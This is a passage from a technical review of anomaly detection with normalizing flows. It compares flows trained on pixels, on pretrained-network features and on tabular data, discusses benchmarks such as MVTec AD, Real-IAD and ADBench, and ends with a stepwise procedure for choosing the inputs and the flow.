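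| Typicality test | None | None | Batch | Equal average likelihoods, as for CelebA against CIFAR-10 |
| Latent length | None | None | Single or batch | FashionMNIST against MNIST |
| Goodness of fit of the latent vector | None | None | Single | Flows that fit the normal data poorly |
| Density-of-states estimation | None | Small density model | Single | Anomalies that match on every statistic |
| Latent term and compressed size | None | File compressor and small mixture model | Single | CIFAR-10 against CelebA, in one of two studies |
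| Likelihood and gradient | None | None | Single | Only moderate detection of damaged photographs |
| Ensemble criterion | None | Several flows | Single | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, in two of three later tests |
| Noise scaled by similarity | ImageNet, through the encoder | Pretrained classifier | Single | Rotated digits |

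## Choosing the inputs: pixels, learned features or tables

The corrections so far all use a flow trained on pixels. A flow can also model other inputs, such as features from an image classifier or a table of measurements. On many of these inputs, the likelihood alone ranks anomalies correctly.

### Features from a trained network

Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which turned each image into a vector of 1,792 features. They then trained a Real NVP with eight coupling layers on these vectors. The table shows the AUROC of this model and of their Real NVP trained on pixels.

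| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |

Features correct the ranking in every row, but the last result is still too weak for most uses. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.733 would mean the flow catches about 22% of house numbers at a 5% false-alarm rate. Kim and Yoon got 0.995 on the same pair without a flow, by comparing each image's features with those of the most similar training image. They used a different classifier, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a flow evidently doesn't always make the best use of good features.

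The experiment also changed the scale and translation networks, which were convolutional in the pixel flow and fully connected in the feature flow. Schirrmeister and colleagues had found that this change alone can improve detection on pixels, so the features may not account for all of the improvement.

An encoder like EfficientNet is not invertible, so the change-of-variables formula covers only the step from features to latent vector. The flow therefore gives the density of the features, not of the image, and can't detect a difference that the encoder discards. Most of these detectors freeze the encoder because training could otherwise make it map every normal image to nearly the same vector. The likelihood would then rise without limit, since the volume term doesn't include the encoder's contraction.

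In *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2026) do train their features, which they use to detect anomalous events in networks that change over time, such as fraudulent payments. An event's features are the difference between the encoder's outputs with and without that event. An extra loss prevents a collapse by keeping the features of normal events between two concentric spheres, and a flow then models their density. Tian and colleagues still advise against a plain percentile cutoff, because a flow can assign high likelihood to anomalies.

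The features also limit what any detector can achieve. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, by Kim, Phee and Yoon, tested a NICE flow on ten sets of image and text features. The flow had the highest AUROC of seven neural detectors on nine of the sets, including CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.953. But it scored only 0.584 on SVHN and 0.501 on IMDB, a set of film reviews. All seven detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.584 on SVHN and between 0.467 and 0.540 on IMDB, so the features probably contain little of the information needed for these two tasks.

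The likelihood can measure image quality when the flow is trained on features from an object detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision* (2023), Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and colleagues trained ten affine coupling layers on YOLOv4 features from COCO, a large and varied photograph collection. Random images, some mostly black and some mostly white, scored clearly lower than photographs, whereas flows trained on pixels tend to give blank images very high likelihoods.

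They then adjusted a camera's exposure, contrast and other settings to maximize the likelihood in 13 difficult scenes. YOLOv4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.46 with the highest-likelihood settings and 0.07 with the lowest. The highest-likelihood settings improved on the camera's defaults by only 0.04 on average, and the change in individual scenes ranged from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.35.

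### Inspecting manufactured parts

Industrial inspection uses the same approach to find scratches, cracks and other defects. The standard benchmark, MVTec AD, contains 5,354 images of ten kinds of object and five textures. Its 3,629 training images show no defects, and researchers usually train a separate detector for each of the 15 categories.

Rudolph, Wandt and Rosenhahn (2020), in *Same Same But DifferNet*, used AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, as a frozen encoder. Their detector, DifferNet, works as follows:

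1. It resizes the image to three resolutions and passes each version through AlexNet.
2. It averages each of AlexNet's 256 feature maps over the whole image, which gives 3 × 256 = 768 features.
3. A flow with eight coupling blocks maps these features to a latent vector z.
4. It repeats this for several rotated copies of the image and averages −log p_Z(z).

DifferNet limits the scale network's influence in two ways. It passes the network's output h through the function (2α/π)·arctan(h/α) with α = 3, which keeps the log-scale s between −3 and 3, so one scaling step can multiply a value by at most about 20. It also omits the volume term from the anomaly score, although training includes it, so a large s can raise an input's score only through its effect on the latent vector.

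DifferNet's average AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.839 for a nearest-neighbour detector on the same features, so the flow contributed a lot here. With only 16 training images per category, DifferNet averaged 0.873, but scored only 0.614 on capsules.

Averaging features over the whole image dilutes small defects. Suppose an encoder produces features at 1,024 locations, and their log-likelihoods vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 nats. A scratch lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats at four locations. The sum over the image has a standard deviation of 320 nats, so the total drop of 200 nats is within normal variation. But each scratched location is 5 standard deviations below average, and if the scores are Gaussian, the chance that any of 1,024 normal locations falls that low is about 0.03%.

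*CFLOW-AD* (Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka, 2021) scores each location separately. Each flow receives the feature vector from one location, and its coupling layers also receive 128 numbers that encode the position, so the same features can be normal at the centre of a part and anomalous at its edge. A separate flow handles each of three encoder layers, and the detector enlarges their likelihood maps to image size and adds them. In one comparison, removing the position code lowered the AUROC for locating defects from 0.974 to 0.969.

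CFLOW-AD reached an AUROC of 0.983 for detecting defective images and 0.986 for locating the defects. PaDiM, which fits a separate Gaussian at each location, reached 0.979 and 0.975. A purely linear flow would learn a Gaussian, so the nonlinear layers add little here.

Part of the advantage also comes from tuning. Gudovskiy and colleagues report each category at the image resolution that gave the best test result. For transistors, the AUROC for locating defects rose from 0.805 at 512×512 pixels to 0.933 at 256×256 and 0.980 at 128×128. With every category at 256×256, the average falls from 0.986 to 0.979, which removes about two-thirds of the lead over PaDiM.

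*FastFlow* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) passes the whole feature map through the flow at once. Its coupling layers split the map by channel, so each location keeps its place, and they compute scale and translation with small convolutions, which can use neighbouring locations. The paper compares this design with CFLOW-AD and with PatchCore, which has no flow and measures how far each patch's features are from stored normal ones. Each table cell gives the AUROC for detecting defective images, then for locating defects.

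| Encoder | PatchCore | CFLOW-AD | FastFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.991 / 0.981 | 0.983 / 0.986 | 0.993 / 0.981 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.965 / 0.979 | 0.956 / 0.979 | 0.987 / 0.981 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0.979 / 0.965 | 0.977 / 0.962 | 0.994 / 0.985 |

With the convolutional encoder, FastFlow is about as accurate as PatchCore, and its main advantage is speed. It adds 34 milliseconds per image, while PatchCore adds 159. PatchCore also shows how much the features matter. It uses a nearest-neighbour method on local features from a better encoder, and it easily beats DifferNet, which uses a flow on older features averaged over the image.

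### Results from 2025 and 2026

MVTec AD now leaves little room for improvement. *Time-reversed Flow Matching with Worst Transport in High-dimensional Latent Space (2025)* reports AUROCs of 0.991 for detection and 0.980 for localization with a continuous flow, no better than FastFlow's 2021 results. On VisA, another set of industrial images, it beat RD and RD++, two methods without flows. *PatchFlow (2026)* reports the best image-level results on both benchmarks. It scores features from neighbouring patches, adds a small module that adapts those features to industrial images, and narrows the networks inside the coupling layers.

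Real-IAD, a harder dataset with photos of each object from several angles, separates the methods more clearly. *Multi-Flow (2025)* compares its own flow, which combines the views, with CFLOW-AD and seven methods without flows. Averaged over 11 product classes, from audio jacks to plastic nuts, its results are 89.0% for Multi-Flow, 88.0% for PatchCore, 86.8% for SimpleNet and 80.3% for CFLOW-AD. Multi-Flow came first in three classes, and methods without flows came first in the other eight.

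CFLOW-AD trails PatchCore by 8 points on these classes, a much larger gap than on the older MVTec AD benchmark. A good result on MVTec AD is therefore weak evidence that a flow will beat a nearest-neighbour search on new products.

### Tables of physics measurements

Tables don't need an encoder because someone has already chosen meaningful columns. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that this choice also influences which rows count as anomalous.

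Kirichenko and colleagues trained Real NVP on HEPMASS and MINIBOONE, two particle-physics datasets whose rows are either signal (the events of interest) or background. They used one class as the normal data and the other as anomalies.

| Normal class | HEPMASS (15 columns) | MINIBOONE (50 columns) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Signal | 0.707 | 0.876 |

No ranking is inverted. Adding the AUROCs for the two directions gives 1.55 for HEPMASS and 1.60 for MINIBOONE, compared with 1.04 for Real NVP on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The training data therefore affect the ranking far more than they do with pixels. Still, if the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, these flows would catch only 19% to 49% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. The experiment included no other detectors, so it doesn't show whether the flow or the difficulty of the task explains the weak detection.

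### Forty-seven tables and thirteen rivals

Kim, Phee and Yoon made that comparison in the study that also tested image and text features. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly detection tasks. For each dataset, they trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies, repeating the experiment ten times. They compared NICE with six classical methods and seven neural ones.

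The next table shows NICE and five competing methods. DRL and ICL are recent neural methods. The local outlier factor compares a row with its neighbours, isolation forest measures how easily random splits isolate a row, and principal component analysis (PCA) uses the error in reconstructing a row from a few components.

| Method | Mean AUROC, one setting for all datasets | Mean AUROC, best setting for each dataset | Average rank (of 14), one setting |
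|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 0.858 | 0.869 | 3.7 |
| DRL | 0.836 | 0.860 | 5.0 |
| ICL | 0.821 | 0.849 | 5.7 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.817 | 0.845 | 6.1 |
| Isolation forest | 0.801 | 0.804 | 6.2 |
| PCA | 0.772 | 0.775 | 7.1 |

NICE had the highest average AUROC and ranked ninth or lower on only 6% of the datasets. It scored below 0.5 on one dataset, yeast, and below 0.6 on four more. A typicality test on the same flow averaged 0.818, so treating unusually high likelihoods as suspicious made detection worse overall.

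The study chose each method's settings by test AUROC, which requires labelled anomalies. Even the first column, which keeps one setting per method, uses the setting with the best average over all 47 datasets. When each method used its best setting for each dataset, NICE's lead over DRL shrank from 0.021 to about 0.010. NICE gained less from this extra tuning than six of the seven other neural methods, which suggests that its settings matter less than theirs. Neither column shows how an untuned flow would perform.

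In smaller tests of problems common in practice, Kim, Phee and Yoon created anomalies by breaking the relationships between columns while keeping each column's values plausible. NICE detected these with an AUROC of 0.9999. They also added anomalies to the training data of three datasets. The AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.04 as the added anomalies rose from 1% to 5% of the number of normal rows.

### A definition that can excuse a reversed ranking

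Kim, Phee and Yoon conclude that likelihood failures are rare in tables, but they define failure relative to other detectors. A flow shows what they call the "counterintuitive phenomenon" when two conditions hold:

- The fraction of rival detectors with a higher AUROC than the flow is greater than β.
- The smallest gap between the flow and any of these better rivals is greater than γ.

No dataset met the definition at any of the values tested, which ranged from 8/13 to 12/13 for β and from 0.3 to 0.6 for γ. Comparing flows with rival detectors is sensible because if every detector does badly, the task may simply be hard, and an AUROC of 0.55 is little evidence of a problem specific to flows.

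But the second condition is much too lenient. Suppose a flow has an AUROC of 0.06, twelve rivals have 0.95 and one has 0.07. The smallest gap is 0.01, so the flow doesn't count as a failure under the definition, even though it ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. The result also depends on the choice of rivals. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a Gaussian scored 0.02 and PixelCNN++ scored 0.16. A Glow with 0.06 would pass when compared with those two. Kim, Phee and Yoon try to prevent this by requiring rivals suited to the field.

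On the yeast dataset, for example, NICE's AUROC is 0.465, so anomalies tend to have higher likelihoods than normal rows. The definition doesn't count this as a failure, because only seven of the 13 rivals did better, one by just 0.0002, and eight also scored below 0.5. That shared difficulty may explain NICE's result, but its ranking is still reversed. Conversely, when γ was lowered far enough for the definition to flag a dataset, the first was Lymphography, on which NICE has an AUROC of 0.975.

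The main conclusion doesn't depend on this definition. Only one of the 47 AUROCs is below 0.5, and no other method beat NICE by more than 0.166 on any dataset. These two results are better evidence than the formal test.

### Why NICE may beat Real NVP on tables

Kim, Phee and Yoon also ran Real NVP on the 47 datasets. NICE, which has no scale network, outperformed it on every aggregate measure.

| Measure | NICE | Real NVP |
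|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| Mean area under the precision-recall curve | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| Average rank | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Ranked first or second | 40% | 30% |
| Ranked ninth or lower | 6% | 9% |

The difference is small, and the comparison slightly favours NICE. The researchers chose NICE's settings from 27 combinations, then reused them for Real NVP, tuning only the learning rate over three values. Real NVP still had a higher mean AUROC than all 13 competing methods.

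The result suggests that a scale network isn't necessary for good detection in tables. Draxler and colleagues proved that constant-volume flows like NICE can't fit every distribution, but a detector only has to rank anomalies below normal rows. Kim, Phee and Yoon leave open why NICE does better.

The scale network may make the flow overconfident. When one column usually predicts another well, a large s heavily penalizes normal rows that deviate slightly from that relationship. Rounded or nearly duplicate columns would make this worse. The masked autoregressive flow, which also predicts a scale for each value, trained stably on only seven of the datasets, and NICE beat it on five of those.

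This explanation is untested. On images, removing the scale network doesn't solve the problem, since Nalisnick and colleagues' constant-volume Glow still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. For a table, though, additive layers are a good starting point, and affine layers should replace them only if they detect more anomalies.

### Intrinsic dimension as a warning sign

Kim, Phee and Yoon attribute the difference between tables and images partly to dimension and partly to correlation between columns. Their theorems on dimension show how an existing likelihood gap can grow with the number of columns. They measure correlation across the whole dataset by dividing its intrinsic dimension by its number of columns. They estimate the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which uses the distances from each row to its two nearest neighbours.

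| Dataset | Columns or pixel values | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| waveform | 21 | 17 | 0.81 |
| magicgamma | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| satellite | 36 | 15 | 0.42 |
| MNIST | 784 | 15 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 11 | 0.004 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 7 | 0.002 |

A low ratio means that the columns largely determine one another, so coupling layers can exploit generic regularities. NICE ranked third or lower on 28 of the 47 tables, and 82% of those had a ratio below 0.5. That percentage is hard to interpret without the same figure for the other 19 tables, and third place among 14 methods is not a poor result.

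A low ratio of intrinsic dimension to columns is a reason to test a flow further, but not enough to reject it. The CIFAR-10 features have an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23 in 512 columns, a ratio of 0.045, yet the flow's AUROC on them was 0.953. The SVHN features have a similar ratio, 0.035, but an AUROC of only 0.584. The ratio also depends on the estimator. For the satellite data, TwoNN gives 15 dimensions and a method based on principal components gives 2.

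Reducing the number of columns doesn't reliably help either. On InternetAds, which has 1,555 columns, NICE's AUROC was 0.875 with all of them and 0.818 with the first 500 principal components. Keeping 450 of those 500 components raised it to 0.858, still below the score with all the columns. Kim, Phee and Yoon warn that their findings may not extend to genomic tables, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns and usually need specialized preprocessing.

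### An order of choice

The evidence suggests choosing the inputs first, then the flow:

1. **List the anomalies that matter and choose inputs that show them.** Use the original columns for an ordinary table. For images, use frozen features, with a score for each location if defects can be small. An encoder trained to recognize objects may ignore a slight change in colour or surface texture, so test it on examples of such faults if they matter.
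2. **Run a simple detector on the same inputs.** A nearest-neighbour search or a single Gaussian takes little work. If known anomalies and normal inputs look alike to several simple methods, as with the SVHN features, better features will probably help more than a flow.
3. **Start with a simple flow.** Use additive layers with fully connected networks for tables. For feature vectors, affine layers with a bounded scale are a reasonable choice, and for feature maps, use convolutions or a position code. Keep the flow only if it beats the simple detector or is usefully faster.
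4. **Test the direction of the score.** Score known anomalies along with deliberately damaged inputs. For images, include blank, blurred and noisy versions. For tables, shuffle one column between rows to break its relationships, and move some rows towards the average. If damaged inputs score as more normal than intact ones, a low-likelihood cutoff will miss faults of that kind.
5. **Inspect the two terms separately.** If the volume term reverses a ranking that the latent term gets right, try additive layers or a tighter limit on s. Compare the versions on the anomalies set aside for tuning, because a better held-out likelihood doesn't guarantee better detection.
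6. **Set the cutoff on fresh normal data, and measure detection on anomalies that played no part in these choices.** Repeat the direction test after any change to the camera, the encoder or the columns.
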